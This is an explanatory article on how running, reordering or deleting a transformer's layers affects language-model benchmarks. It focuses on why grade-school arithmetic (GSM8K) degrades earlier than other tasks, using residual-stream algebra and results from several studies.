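# Why arithmetic and multi-step reasoning suffer most when transformer layers are run in parallel

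## How a transformer's layers are run in parallel or out of order

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, predicts the next word of a text by passing the text through a stack of layers in a fixed order. If researchers run a trained model's middle layers in parallel or in random order, it still answers many questions about word sense and everyday events, but its ability to solve grade-school arithmetic problems collapses early. This is odd because rearranging the layers should make the model fail at everything if they depend closely on one another, and should have no effect if they work independently.

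### Layers and the residual stream

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. Each layer then adds its output to the vector at every token position, so the vector after any layer is the original plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They treat it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and layers can pass information to later layers only through it.

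A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions. For each token it works out how much weight to give to the token itself and to each earlier one, and brings over a weighted mixture of what it finds there. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) part works on each position separately, multiplying the vector by large matrices with a nonlinear function in between. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out layer l in three lines:

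aₗ = Attentionₗ(Norm(hₗ))

mₗ = MLPₗ(Norm(hₗ + aₗ))

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + aₗ + mₗ

Here hₗ is the residual stream on its way into the layer, and Norm rescales a vector to a standard size before either part uses it. The MLP takes the attention output of its own layer as input, so even a single layer contains one serial step. For most purposes the two outputs can go together as the layer's update, fₗ(hₗ) = aₗ + mₗ, and the rule becomes

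hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + fₗ(hₗ).

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To write an answer longer than one token, it picks a token, appends it to the text and runs all the layers again.

Applying the rule from the bottom layer to the top gives a final vector equal to the sum h₀ + f₀(h₀) + f₁(h₁) + f₂(h₂) and so on. The order of the layers matters only because it determines each layer's input. For example, h₂ already contains the updates from layers 0 and 1, which f₂ may or may not use. Every experiment described below changes these inputs.

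### The interventions

Three consecutive layers have updates f₁, f₂ and f₃. The residual stream entering the first layer is h, and its intermediate values are a and b.

| Way of running the layers | Computation |
|---|---|
| Ordinary order | a = h + f₁(h); b = a + f₂(a); output = b + f₃(b) |
| Parallel execution | output = h + f₁(h) + f₂(h) + f₃(h) |
| Pairwise parallel execution | a = h + f₁(h) + f₂(h); output = a + f₃(a) |
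| Shuffling, here in the order 2, 3, 1 | a = h + f₂(h); b = a + f₃(a); output = b + f₁(b) |
| Reversal | a = h + f₃(h); b = a + f₂(a); output = b + f₁(b) |
| Deletion of the second layer | a = h + f₁(h); output = a + f₃(a) |

Most of these come from two studies. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett and colleagues, 2024) mainly uses Llama 2 7B, an openly available model from Meta with 32 layers. It alters a block of layers centred on the middle of the stack, widens the block step by step, and runs the layers outside it as usual. For shuffling, it averages the scores over ten random orders. *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs* (Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues, 2025) uses the same model but tests every contiguous stretch of layers, and draws a new random order each time the shuffled model runs.

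Pairwise parallel execution comes from the second study. Applied to layers 15 to 19, it runs 15 and 16 in parallel, passes their combined result to 17 and 18, which also run in parallel, and then runs 19 alone. The idea was that order should matter less between neighbouring layers than between distant ones. To test this, Calvo González and colleagues measured perplexity on ordinary text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. The intact model scored 6.2. Running layers 17 to 27 all in parallel raised perplexity to 9.3, while running a much longer stretch, layers 4 to 29, in pairs raised it to 9.1.

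The motive was speed, since layers that share an input can run on separate chips at the same time. In the journal version, González, Paliotta and colleagues (2026) report 1.19 times the throughput on Llama 2 7B, with a 1.5% loss in average benchmark accuracy.

With a few exceptions, researchers keep the weights frozen after rearranging the layers. Sun and colleagues followed the standard procedure for BERT, an older model, which includes further training, and in a side experiment they also retrained Llama 2 7B on science exam questions after deleting some of its layers. Calvo González and colleagues measured, in a separate experiment, how much of the accuracy lost to parallel execution such training recovers. Freezing the weights makes the results informative about the original model, since any ability that survives must already have been in them. But without retraining, layer 17 has only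 ever received the output of layer 16, and rearranging the layers gives it a different input. A score can therefore fall because a layer lacks a result it needed or merely because its input is unfamiliar, and the drop alone isn't enough to determine which.

"Parallel layers" can also refer to the design of Google's PaLM models, in which attention and MLP run side by side within each layer (Scotti and Carman, 2024). The layers themselves still run one after another.

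### What parallel execution removes

The easiest case is one in which every update is linear, so that fₗ(h) = Aₗh for some matrix Aₗ. Running a layer then means multiplying the stream by (I + Aₗ), where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it was. Two layers in sequence give

(I + A₂)(I + A₁) = I + A₁ + A₂ + A₂A₁,

and the same two in parallel give I + A₁ + A₂. The whole difference is A₂A₁, which is what the second layer does with the first layer's update. Everything that each layer does with the original input survives.

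The product A₂A₁ may well be zero. Elhage and colleagues point out that an attention head, one of the many small units that make up the attention part of a layer, often works in only 64 or 128 of the stream's thousands of dimensions. If the first layer adds its update in directions that the second does not read, A₂A₁ is zero and running the layers in parallel loses nothing. Otherwise, the model can lose a whole ability. Elhage and colleagues studied toy transformers built only of attention, and observe that without composition between heads, a two-layer model is just a one-layer model with extra heads. Running the layers of a trained two-layer model in parallel turns it into such a one-layer model. In their toy models, the second layer had made possible the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. The induction head relies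 on a head in the layer below that has already marked each position with the token before it.

With three layers the sequential product has eight terms:

I + A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₂A₁ + A₃A₁ + A₃A₂ + A₃A₂A₁.

Parallel execution keeps the first four terms. Pairwise parallel execution, with layers 1 and 2 as the pair, keeps six and drops A₂A₁ and A₃A₂A₁. Deleting layer 2 leaves I, A₁, A₃ and A₃A₁, removing the layer's own contribution and every chain through it. Unlike parallel execution and deletion, reordering also adds terms. The order 2, 3, 1 keeps five of the original terms and adds A₁A₂, A₁A₃ and A₁A₃A₂, in which a layer acts on the output of one that used to come after it. Full reversal keeps only the four terms that parallel execution keeps and adds four new ones. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, described image-recognition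 networks in the same way, with each term as a path that enters some layers and bypasses others. Deleting a layer halves the number of paths, and reordering removes some paths while creating others that never occurred in training.

For m layers, the sequential product has 2ᵐ terms, because each layer is either in a given chain or not, and the parallel sum has m + 1. With ten layers, that is 1,024 terms versus 11. Running layers in parallel pairs is much less disruptive because it keeps most of the two-layer products. The 26 layers from 4 to 29 give 325 of these products, one for each choice of an earlier and a later layer. Pairwise execution loses the 13 whose layers are in the same pair and keeps the other 312, while running all 26 layers in parallel would lose all 325. Pairing also shortens the longest possible chain from 26 layers to 13, so a computation that needed 20 steps in a row would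 still fail.

The number of missing terms is a poor guide to the damage, though, because most of them may be tiny. Suppose the stream is a single number and each of ten layers adds a tenth of whatever it receives. An input of 1 becomes 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.59, when the layers run in sequence, and 2 when they run in parallel. The 1,013 missing terms together account for the difference of 0.59, and 0.45 of that comes from the 45 two-layer products. If each layer adds only a hundredth, the results are 1.105 and 1.100, so the missing terms add less than 0.005. Real layers do not all push in the same direction, so this example is closer to a worst case, but it shows that the outcome depends on how large the updates are relative to the stream and how much later layers respond to them. Veit and colleagues found that, for most blocks, removing one block from a trained 54-block network made no noticeable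 difference to accuracy, even though it destroyed half of the network's paths, about nine quadrillion of them.

### Nonlinear layers

Actual transformer layers are not linear. Attention weights depend on the input, the MLP has a nonlinear function in the middle, and Norm divides by the vector's length. For two layers the missing piece is then

f₂(h + f₁(h)) − f₂(h),

the difference between what the second layer adds when the first has already acted and what it adds when the first has not. This expression is exact, and for linear layers it reduces to A₂A₁h. With a third layer there is a further piece of the same kind, f₃ evaluated on the stream it would normally have received minus f₃(h).

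When updates are small, calculus gives an approximation that looks much like the linear case. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, multiply every update by a small factor λ and expand the whole stack in powers of λ:

output = h + λ Σ fᵢ(h) + λ² Σ f′ⱼ(h) fᵢ(h) + terms in λ³ and higher.

The last sum runs over all pairs with layer i before layer j, and f′ⱼ(h) is the matrix of derivatives that describes how layer j's update changes when its input changes slightly. Dherin and Munn used the formula to explain why very deep networks are unstable in training, but it also applies here. Running layers in parallel and summing their updates reproduces only the terms with no λ or a single λ. The total number of terms is no longer exactly 2ᵐ, because higher derivatives enter, and Dherin and Munn give the binomial count only as a lower bound for each order. The approximation can also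 fail when a modest update from one layer switches the next layer's attention from one token to another, because the change that parallel execution misses is then much larger than the update that caused it.

Calvo González and colleagues used two versions of parallel execution, both of which run layers in pairs. In the plain version, each layer's attention output feeds its own MLP, and nothing passes between the two layers. This ran badly on graphics processors, so the version they timed and scored on benchmarks adds both attention outputs to the residual stream before either MLP runs. It also averages the weights of the two normalisation steps that precede the MLPs. The later layer's MLP therefore receives the earlier layer's attention output but not its MLP output, and the later layer's attention still receives nothing from the earlier layer. The benchmark scores thus come from a version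 that withholds slightly less from the later layer than strict parallel execution does, but also gives the earlier layer's MLP an input it never had in training, the later layer's attention output.

### Summing the updates or averaging the outputs

The formulas so far add the updates of the parallel layers together, as Calvo González and colleagues do. Sun and colleagues average the layers' outputs instead. Each of m layers starts from h and produces h + fᵢ(h), and the mean of these is

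h + (1/m)[f₁(h) + f₂(h) + … + fₘ(h)].

Averaging the updates from m parallel layers shrinks each one to 1/m of its size. With ten layers in parallel, each contributes a tenth of what it computed, so the block adds about as much as one average layer. In the toy example above, where each layer adds a tenth of its input, the averaged output is 1.1, compared with 2 for the sum and 2.59 for the ordinary sequence. Normalisation in later layers does not correct this, because it rescales the whole vector and leaves the updates just as small in proportion to h.

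Averaging removes the products between layers and most of the single-layer terms, and its effect is close in size to that of deleting the layers. Reversing the layers instead applies every update at full strength. This may explain a result that Sun and colleagues found curious, that parallel layers did worse than the same layers in reverse order. Counting terms alone would predict the opposite, because reversal preserves no more of the original terms and adds products that the original doesn't contain. A task may therefore fail under averaging because it needs serial composition or because it needs larger updates.

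Summing has the opposite weakness. If three layers would each supply the same missing feature, the second and third normally add little because the first has already supplied it. When all three receive the same input, they all add the feature, and the stream ends up with three times the intended amount. Algebraically, parallel execution omits a negative product term. The model may therefore get the answer wrong even when the task doesn't depend on a chain of reasoning steps.

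### The benchmarks

The tests in these studies differ in subject and in how the model answers. In five of them, the model chooses among the options given, usually based on the probability it assigns to each.

- MMLU has four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, from law to abstract algebra.
- ARC consists of school science questions, most with four options, in an easy set and a "challenge" set.
- HellaSwag describes an everyday situation and offers four continuations, one of them sensible.
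- WinoGrande gives a sentence with a gap and two candidates for it, where the choice turns on what the sentence means.
- PIQA asks which of two methods would achieve a practical goal, such as a household repair.

The other three supply no options.

- GSM8K contains grade-school mathematics word problems; the model writes out a solution, and only the final number counts.
- TriviaQA poses trivia questions, and the model generates a short answer for comparison with a list of accepted ones.
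- LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage, which readers can guess from the whole passage but rarely from the final sentence alone; Sun and colleagues score it by perplexity.

Guessing scores about 25% on a four-option test, 50% on a two-option test, and close to 0% on GSM8K or TriviaQA. The same drop in accuracy is therefore a larger loss on tests where guessing scores higher. A fall from 75% to 65% leaves 60% of the above-chance score on WinoGrande (15 of 25 points), which has two options, and 87% on GSM8K. To correct for this, Sun and colleagues rescale each Llama 2 score so that 0 is guessing and 1 is the intact model. The rescaled score, called chance-corrected retention, is the new score minus chance, divided by the original score minus chance.

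## Which tasks lose most

When researchers rearrange a model's middle layers, performance on grade-school mathematics usually declines first. The other tasks are harder to rank because scores on exam knowledge and science questions hold up well in some models and fall sharply in others. These scores also depend heavily on how many layers the researchers alter.

### Rearranging the middle of Llama 2

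Sun and colleagues test Llama 2 7B on ARC, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, GSM8K and LAMBADA as the altered block grows from one layer to almost the whole stack. They publish the scores only as curves, so readers can see which tasks fall early and which fall late, but not the exact size of the gap.

As more of the middle layers run in parallel, GSM8K scores drop early and steeply, while scores on every other benchmark decline gradually. In one wrong answer that Sun and colleagues print, the model sets up a shopping bill correctly but gets the multiplications wrong, even with only a few layers in parallel.

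Judged by the median of the rescaled benchmark scores, deleting the middle layers does more harm than running them in parallel, which does more harm than reversing them, which in turn does more harm than putting them in random order. Deletion does more harm than reversal, so the middle layers still contribute something useful when their input comes from the wrong neighbour.

Running the layers in random order probably works better than reversing them because it preserves more of the original order. A shuffle keeps any given pair of layers in order half the time, while a reversal never does. In the linear case, a shuffle keeps on average half of the two-layer products, a sixth of the three-layer products and one in 24 of the four-layer products. Only one shuffle in 120 would preserve a particular chain of five layers within the block. The slow decline of the median under shuffling is therefore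 evidence that most of these benchmarks don't depend on long, fixed chains of layers through the middle of the model.

The median score is weaker evidence about mathematics. It depends on the tests in the middle of the range, so the GSM8K score could fall to zero without moving it much. The ranking of interventions therefore mostly describes how the other tasks respond.

The middle layers must be making different contributions, even though many tasks survive a change in their order. When Sun and colleagues replaced the whole middle block with copies of the centre layer, keeping the number of layers unchanged, scores fell quickly to the level of guessing. This was the most harmful intervention they tried, much worse than deleting the block. Their measurements suggest that the copied layer keeps pushing the residual stream in similar directions, until the stream no longer resembles anything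 the final layers received in training.

The middle layers seem to share a common format. Sun and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the residual stream at different depths, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the 40-layer Llama 2 13B, the layers fell into four or five groups: layer 0, layers 1 to 3, a large middle group, and the last one or two layers. Within the middle group, similarity was high even between layers far apart. Some of this similarity is automatic, because the stream at layer 20 still contains everything it had at layer 10. But it also fits the finding that swapping and skipping single layers did little damage in the middle of Llama 2 7B and a great deal near the start.

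### Sun and colleagues' explanation

Sun and colleagues found that GSM8K and ARC had the steepest declines under most interventions, including layer deletion, reversal and parallel execution. WinoGrande and HellaSwag, which they call "semantic" tasks, declined less. They conclude that mathematical and reasoning tasks depend more on layer order, and suggest that some step-by-step reasoning happens within a single pass through the model.

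Sun and colleagues compare the middle layers to an assembly line of painters. Each painter receives a canvas, adds a few strokes or none, and passes it on. The painters understand one another's work, so they can swap places without ruining the painting. The order hardly matters for a collage, but it matters more for a precise architectural scene, where some parts have to be in place before others can go on top. Sun and colleagues offer this analogy as a way of thinking about the results and don't claim that it is a theory.

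The explanation is reasonable, but the curves alone don't establish it, because GSM8K also falls fastest when layers are deleted and the rest stay in their original order. Deletion breaks every chain that runs through a deleted layer, so it should hurt a task that needs serial composition, but it should also hurt a task that is sensitive to any disruption. Isolating the effect of order would require testing whether switching from deletion to reversal hurts GSM8K more than HellaSwag. Sun and colleagues compare tasks under each intervention, and compare interventions using the median, but they don't report how the difference between interventions varies by task.

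GSM8K accuracy also falls steeply when the layers run in reverse order, which leaves their updates at full strength. The smaller updates produced by averaging therefore can't be the only reason accuracy falls when layers run in parallel, though unfamiliar inputs may be another.

ARC fits poorly in the reasoning group because many school science questions ask for a fact, such as which material conducts electricity. Sun and colleagues correctly describe it in one place as a set of science exam questions, but in another as "abstract" reasoning. An unrelated test of abstract grid puzzles has the same initials. A steep decline on ARC might reflect lost knowledge as easily as broken reasoning, so it supports the claim about order less than the GSM8K result does.

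### Larger models, Mistral, Pythia and BERT

Sun and colleagues also ran the deletion experiment on Llama 2 13B and the 80-layer Llama 2 70B. Plotted against the percentage of layers deleted, the scores followed a similar trend for all three sizes. A larger model can therefore lose more layers for the same drop in score, but not a clearly larger share of them. This comparison covers only deletion, so it doesn't show whether a larger model copes better with parallel execution.

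Mistral 7B followed nearly the same pattern as Llama 2 7B across the interventions, which did not surprise Sun and colleagues because the two models have similar architectures. Pythia 6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in the order of its layers.

Pythia tolerates reordering less well than Llama does, although all of these models have a residual stream, so having one is not enough to make layers interchangeable. Tolerance must also depend on something else, perhaps the training data, the length of training or details of the architecture. Sun and colleagues do not determine which. Results about the middle layers of Llama 2 may therefore not hold for other transformers.

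BERT-Large has 24 layers and 340 million parameters, and it reads a whole text at once instead of predicting the next word. Its performance also declined gradually when layers were deleted, reordered or run in parallel. But it was tested on GLUE, a collection of language tasks such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a review is positive, or whether one sentence follows from another. None of these tasks involves calculation, so the BERT results support the part of the claim about semantic tasks but don't test the part about mathematics. Sun and colleagues ran the experiments both on the standard version with further training and on a version with BERT's own weights frozen, where only an added output layer was trained.

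### Multiple-choice accuracy with layers in pairs

Calvo González and colleagues publish exact scores, so readers can calculate how much of each ability the model keeps. They also run layers in parallel in pairs, which is a much milder change than running a whole block in parallel.

The researchers used perplexity to decide which layers to pair. For Llama 2 7B, perplexity was lowest when the paired stretch ended at layer 28, whatever its length, so they fixed the end there and extended the stretch towards the start of the model. For Llama 3.2 3B, a newer and smaller model with 28 layers, the best end point was layer 25. The last few layers of both models stayed in sequence, consistent with Sun and colleagues' finding that the final layers differ from the middle ones.

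In their most parallel setting for Llama 2 7B, Calvo González and colleagues group layers between 10 and 28 into nine pairs and run the two layers in each pair in parallel. Each pair counts as one step, so the model takes 23 steps in sequence instead of 32. They call this number the effective depth, but it does not measure how many of those steps build on earlier results.

In the table, all figures are percentages, and the last column gives chance-corrected retention, calculated from the unrounded scores.

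| Test | Guessing | Intact model | Nine pairs | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25 | 46 | 35 | 49 |
| ARC-Challenge | 25 | 52 | 45 | 74 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 74 | 69 | 80 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 78 | 74 | 91 |
| ARC-Easy | 25 | 81 | 77 | 92 |
| PIQA | 50 | 80 | 78 | 94 |

WinoGrande and HellaSwag both lose about five points, but WinoGrande's loss is about twice as large when measured as a share of the score above random guessing.

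MMLU scores fall the most, with Llama 2 7B losing half of its above-chance score. Most MMLU questions test recall of textbook knowledge, so this drop complicates the idea that running layers in parallel harms reasoning but not knowledge. The model's score on PIQA, which tests practical judgement, hardly changes. MMLU includes several mathematics subjects, which the published average does not separate from the rest, but they are too small a part of the test to explain the drop on their own.

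The drop is also sudden. With seven pairs, the model still scores 45% on MMLU, almost the same as when intact. An eighth pair lowers the score to 41% and a ninth to 35%. MMLU would rank among the most robust tasks at seven pairs, but it ranks last at nine. Calvo González and colleagues observe the same pattern in the average over all tests, which declines gradually and then falls sharply. For Llama 2 7B, they place the start of the sharp fall at seven pairs.

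The base model's poor result on MMLU does not carry over to the chat version of Llama 2 7B, which has the same architecture and further training for conversation. Even at nine pairs, the chat version falls only from 47% to 43%, a retention of 80%. The base model's result is therefore a reason not to assume that parallel execution spares knowledge questions, but it isn't good evidence that they are especially vulnerable.

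ARC gives a cleaner comparison because its two sets share a subject and a format. The model keeps 92% of its above-chance score on the easy set and 74% on the challenge set. Harder questions might need more sequential steps, or the model might already have been less confident on them, so that a small disturbance is enough to make it choose a wrong option.

### GSM8K with layers in pairs

The accuracy table has no GSM8K score for the base version of Llama 2 7B. Its average covers only multiple-choice tests, so the small average loss doesn't measure the effect on arithmetic. In a revised version of the paper, Calvo González and colleagues added GSM8K scores for several models trained to follow instructions, including two sizes of Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba.

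The chat version of Llama 2 7B solves 23% of GSM8K problems when intact and 7% when nine pairs of its layers run in parallel. It keeps 30% of its original score on GSM8K, compared with 80% on MMLU and 91% on PIQA.

Qwen3 is more informative because it solves most of these problems before any layers are run in parallel. The 4B model, with 36 layers, solves 85% of them, and the 14B model, with 40 layers, solves 82%. The next table shows both models' chance-corrected retention in percent, taking chance on GSM8K to be zero.

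| Model and number of pairs | GSM8K | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | WinoGrande | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, five | 63 | 97 | 85 | 98 | 90 | 93 |
| Qwen3 4B, seven | 21 | 85 | 75 | 81 | 80 | 93 |
| Qwen3 14B, five | 75 | 98 | 96 | 96 | 92 | 97 |
| Qwen3 14B, six | 92 | 97 | 92 | 97 | 91 | 93 |
| Qwen3 14B, eight | 79 | 90 | 84 | 90 | 85 | 93 |
| Qwen3 14B, eleven | 19 | 64 | 67 | 64 | 67 | 87 |

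The 4B model loses most in mathematics. With five pairs of layers run in parallel, it loses more than a third of its GSM8K score, while its MMLU and WinoGrande scores barely change. With nine pairs, it solves fewer than 4% of the GSM8K problems but keeps 42% of its above-chance score on MMLU and 58% on ARC-Challenge.

The 14B model shows this pattern less consistently. With six pairs, it retains about as much of its performance on GSM8K as on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. With eight pairs it again retains slightly less on GSM8K than on the other two, and with eleven it retains far less. Calvo González and colleagues write that GSM8K drops severely even at low levels of parallelism, which is true of the 4B model but only partly true of the 14B one.

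The 14B model solves 75% of the problems with six pairs, but only 62% with five. GSM8K has over a thousand test problems, so a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The sixth pair restores none of the serial steps that the first five removed, so missing steps can't fully explain the lower score at five pairs. The sixth pair may happen to cancel a distortion that the others caused, or it may change how the model writes out its answers.

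The loss also depends on model size, beyond what the number of steps would predict. Running seven pairs of layers in parallel in the 4B model, or eight in the 14B model, affects about 40% of the layers in each, but the 4B model keeps 21% of its GSM8K score and the 14B model keeps 79%. Calvo González and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust to parallel execution, and suggest that the layers of smaller models depend on each other more closely.

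However, both models keep about a fifth of their GSM8K score when 29 steps are left in sequence, which takes seven pairs in the 4B model and eleven in the 14B model. The instruction-trained version of Llama 3.2 3B has only 28 layers, yet it solves 65% of the problems when intact. If there is a minimum number of sequential steps, it depends on how a particular model has learned to do the task, and can't be determined from the problems alone.

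Calvo González and colleagues explain the GSM8K result differently from Sun and colleagues. They cite earlier research that found that language models handle arithmetic with special circuits in a small set of parameters, and that pruning parameters specific to mathematics lowered accuracy by 17%. In their view, parallel execution in the later layers disturbs these "fragile and sparse" circuits but leaves general language ability mostly intact. This explanation could hold even if mathematics needed no more sequential steps than other tasks, because slightly wrong inputs could break a small circuit contained in a single layer.

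This account is somewhat more plausible because pairing removes so little. Nine pairs remove only nine of the 153 two-layer products, though they remove a larger share of the longer chains. Serial composition could explain the collapse on GSM8K only if the calculation depends on results passed between adjacent layers, or on chains long enough that they probably include both layers of some pair. Either could be true, but the accuracy scores alone can't show it.

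### Support from other studies, and the lack of multi-hop tests

Csordás and colleagues treat the special sensitivity of mathematics as settled. They focus most of their experiments on mathematics because, they write, earlier work found it to be the domain most sensitive to changes to a model's layers. They cite three studies of robustness. The study by Sun and colleagues supports the claim on GSM8K. The second removed up to half of a model's layers with little effect on MMLU, but performance on mathematics did not hold up as well. They cite the third only for the general finding that models tolerate skipping layers and swapping neighbouring ones, except in the first and last few layers.

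The two studies that separate mathematics from other tasks agree, though their methods differ. *Transformer Layers as Painters* covers deleting layers, reordering them and running them in parallel, while the pruning study deletes layers and then briefly retrains the model. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025), which also deletes layers, found that accuracy on GSM8K depends strongly on the middle and deep layers. This is good evidence that mathematics is easy to damage, but there is less evidence that it is especially sensitive to the loss of serial steps, because deletion removes more than serial steps.

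The parallel experiments also test mathematics almost entirely with GSM8K, whose problems combine several abilities. The model has to understand a short story, choose the right operations, carry them out and write a solution of several lines. A lower final score could come from a failure in any of these.

Multi-hop questions would make a useful comparison. A question such as "In which country was the author of this novel born?" requires two facts in order, but neither arithmetic nor a long written answer. If parallel execution mainly disrupts serial composition, accuracy on such questions should fall early, even when the model still knows each fact separately. Neither Sun et al. nor Calvo González et al. include a multi-hop benchmark. Csordás et al. study multi-hop questions, but they skip layers or erase information from the residual stream rather than run layers in parallel. The claim that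 parallel execution harms multi-step reasoning in general therefore rests mainly on results from grade-school word problems.

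## General fragility and scoring as rival explanations

GSM8K could be the first benchmark to fail even if mathematics needed no more serial composition than other tasks. Arithmetic might break under any kind of damage to the model, not only damage that changes the order of the layers. Alternatively, the gap might come from scoring. A GSM8K solution is marked correct only if several lines of working end in exactly the right number, while on HellaSwag the model only has to rank the sensible ending above three others.

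### Deleting one layer at a time

Mathematics is much more fragile than recall when a single layer is deleted. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) set all the weights of one layer at a time to zero, so that the layer added nothing to the residual stream. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, each in a base version and three versions with further training. Removing the most important layers cut accuracy by 60–80% on GSM8K and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The largest drops on TriviaQA were 10–30%.

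Most of the harm to mathematics came from deleting layer 23 in Qwen and layers 15 and 18 in Llama. The same layers mattered in all four versions of each model and at every level of difficulty. This is evidence against the idea that arithmetic breaks under any damage, because deleting one middle layer should then hurt about as much as deleting another. It is equally strong evidence against one long chain running through all the middle layers, because every middle layer would then be critical. A small circuit in a few layers or a short chain fits the results better.

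Deletion alone can't distinguish between those two, but layer 18 of Llama offers a hint. Removing its MLP did about as much damage as removing the whole layer, while removing its attention did little damage. An MLP works on one position at a time, so if the important calculation happens where the model writes the answer, attention in earlier layers must have already moved the numbers there, which would be a serial step. But if the MLP does its important work at the positions of the numbers themselves, it could rely much less on earlier layers.

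### Long reasoning after one or two deletions

Scores fall even more on tests that require longer solutions. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) deleted layers from Qwen3 8B, which has 36, and from s1.1-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 7B fine-tuned to reason at length. Their hardest test was AIME24, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition that can take a model thousands of tokens to solve. Qwen3 8B's MMLU score declined gradually as they removed layers, but its AIME24 score was close to zero once 10% were gone.

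Wang and colleagues also write that AIME24 performance collapses after a single layer is deleted, but their later experiments don't support this for Qwen3 8B. With one layer deleted and up to 8,192 tokens for reasoning, it still solved more than 40% of the problems, averaged over three ways of shortening the model. The benefit of longer reasoning disappeared only after two or three deletions. The s1.1-7B model was more fragile, and deleting one layer seriously harmed it.

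Wang and colleagues removed each layer in turn and found that almost every layer mattered for AIME24, while Nepal and colleagues found only a few critical layers on shorter problems. Both findings can be right. If losing a certain layer caused one extra error in every hundred steps of working, most GSM8K solutions would still be correct and the layer would look unimportant, but a solution with a hundred steps would usually fail.

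The shortened models also tended to repeat themselves. Wang and colleagues counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least ten times. For s1.1-7B, the share of looping responses rose from 30% to 83% when they deleted the layer that appeared to change the residual stream least. For Qwen3 8B, it rose from 10% to 40% after one such deletion and to 100% after two. A multiple-choice test that compares the probabilities of given options can't detect this failure, because the model generates no text.

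Looping doesn't account for all of the lost accuracy. After fine-tuning on worked solutions, the shortened models almost stopped looping but were still much less accurate than the original models. Penalising repeated tokens lowered accuracy further. At the strongest penalty, the accuracy of Qwen3 8B with one layer missing fell from 48% to 12%.

### Damage that leaves the order intact

Quantization is a better test of general fragility than deleting layers. It stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to one of a small number of values, 16 for 4-bit storage. The layers still run in their usual order, and their inputs change only through rounding errors. If mathematics is also the first ability to degrade under quantization, some of its fragility is unrelated to layer order.

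In *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested 293 quantized versions of Qwen3 and Llama 3 models on 14 benchmarks, grouped into memorization, application and reasoning. After they corrected for guessing, reasoning depended most on precision. The reasoning group includes GSM8K, but its other four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and two of these (ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA) consist of science questions. The result is therefore some evidence that harder questions are fragile in general, but weaker evidence that arithmetic is especially fragile.

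*Quantization Meets Reasoning* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2025) studied only mathematics. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by some of the models it tested, at full precision and under two common 4-bit rounding methods, AWQ and GPTQ. MATH is a larger collection of competition problems like those in MATH500.

| Model | Test | Full precision | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 80.0 | 79.5 | 78.9 |
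| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 50.7 | 46.4 | 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 87.0 | 86.5 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 72.5 | 69.8 | 69.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GSM8K | 45.6 | 39.1 | 39.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MATH | 20.6 | 16.2 | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | GSM8K | 43.4 | 27.1 | 26.6 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | MATH | 24.0 | 8.0 | 7.2 |

Rounding every weight in an 8-billion-parameter model to 4 bits barely affects its GSM8K score, so not all damage breaks grade-school arithmetic. But the smallest model loses more than a third of its score on GSM8K and about two thirds on MATH. Without testing another ability on the same models, we can't tell whether 4-bit rounding spares mathematics in particular in the larger models or does little damage to any ability.

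Li and colleagues also classified the mistakes, using five language models as judges and people to settle disagreements. Quantization mainly increased method errors, such as misapplying a standard procedure, and execution errors, such as failing to carry a digit. It increased misunderstandings of the problem less. Models with deleted or parallel layers make similar calculation errors, so we can't infer from a wrong multiplication alone that a serial step is missing.

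### What reversing the layers adds

In the linear case, reversing the order of layers, unlike deleting them, keeps every layer's direct contribution and changes only the chains between layers. GSM8K accuracy in Llama 2 7B still falls steeply under reversal. This rules out the simplest fragility explanation, that mathematics suffers because it needs more of the model's total content than other tasks do.

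A more careful version of the fragility explanation could still account for the reversal result. Reversal creates new products that could act like noise, and if arithmetic tolerates noise badly, it will fail under reversal even if it needed none of the lost chains. The reversal result therefore makes serial composition more plausible than the deletion results do, but it can't distinguish the effect of losing the order from the effect of any added noise.

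### Position and replaceability

Deletion and reversal also measure different things about a layer. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) separates the two with tests on pairs of layers. The replacement test overwrites one layer with a copy of the other, so the copied layer runs twice and the overwritten one doesn't run at all. The interchange test swaps the two layers, so each still runs once. The paper measures the effect by KL divergence, which is zero if the model's next-token probabilities are unchanged and grows as they shift.

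The linear formula shows why the tests differ. Two neighbouring layers in their usual order give (I + A₂)(I + A₁). Interchanging them changes the result by

A₁A₂ − A₂A₁,

and replacing the second with a copy of the first changes it by

(A₁ − A₂)(I + A₁).

The interchange formula contains only products of two updates, which are small if the updates are small, while the replacement formula contains the difference between the updates themselves. Two layers can therefore do quite different work and still be swapped with little effect.

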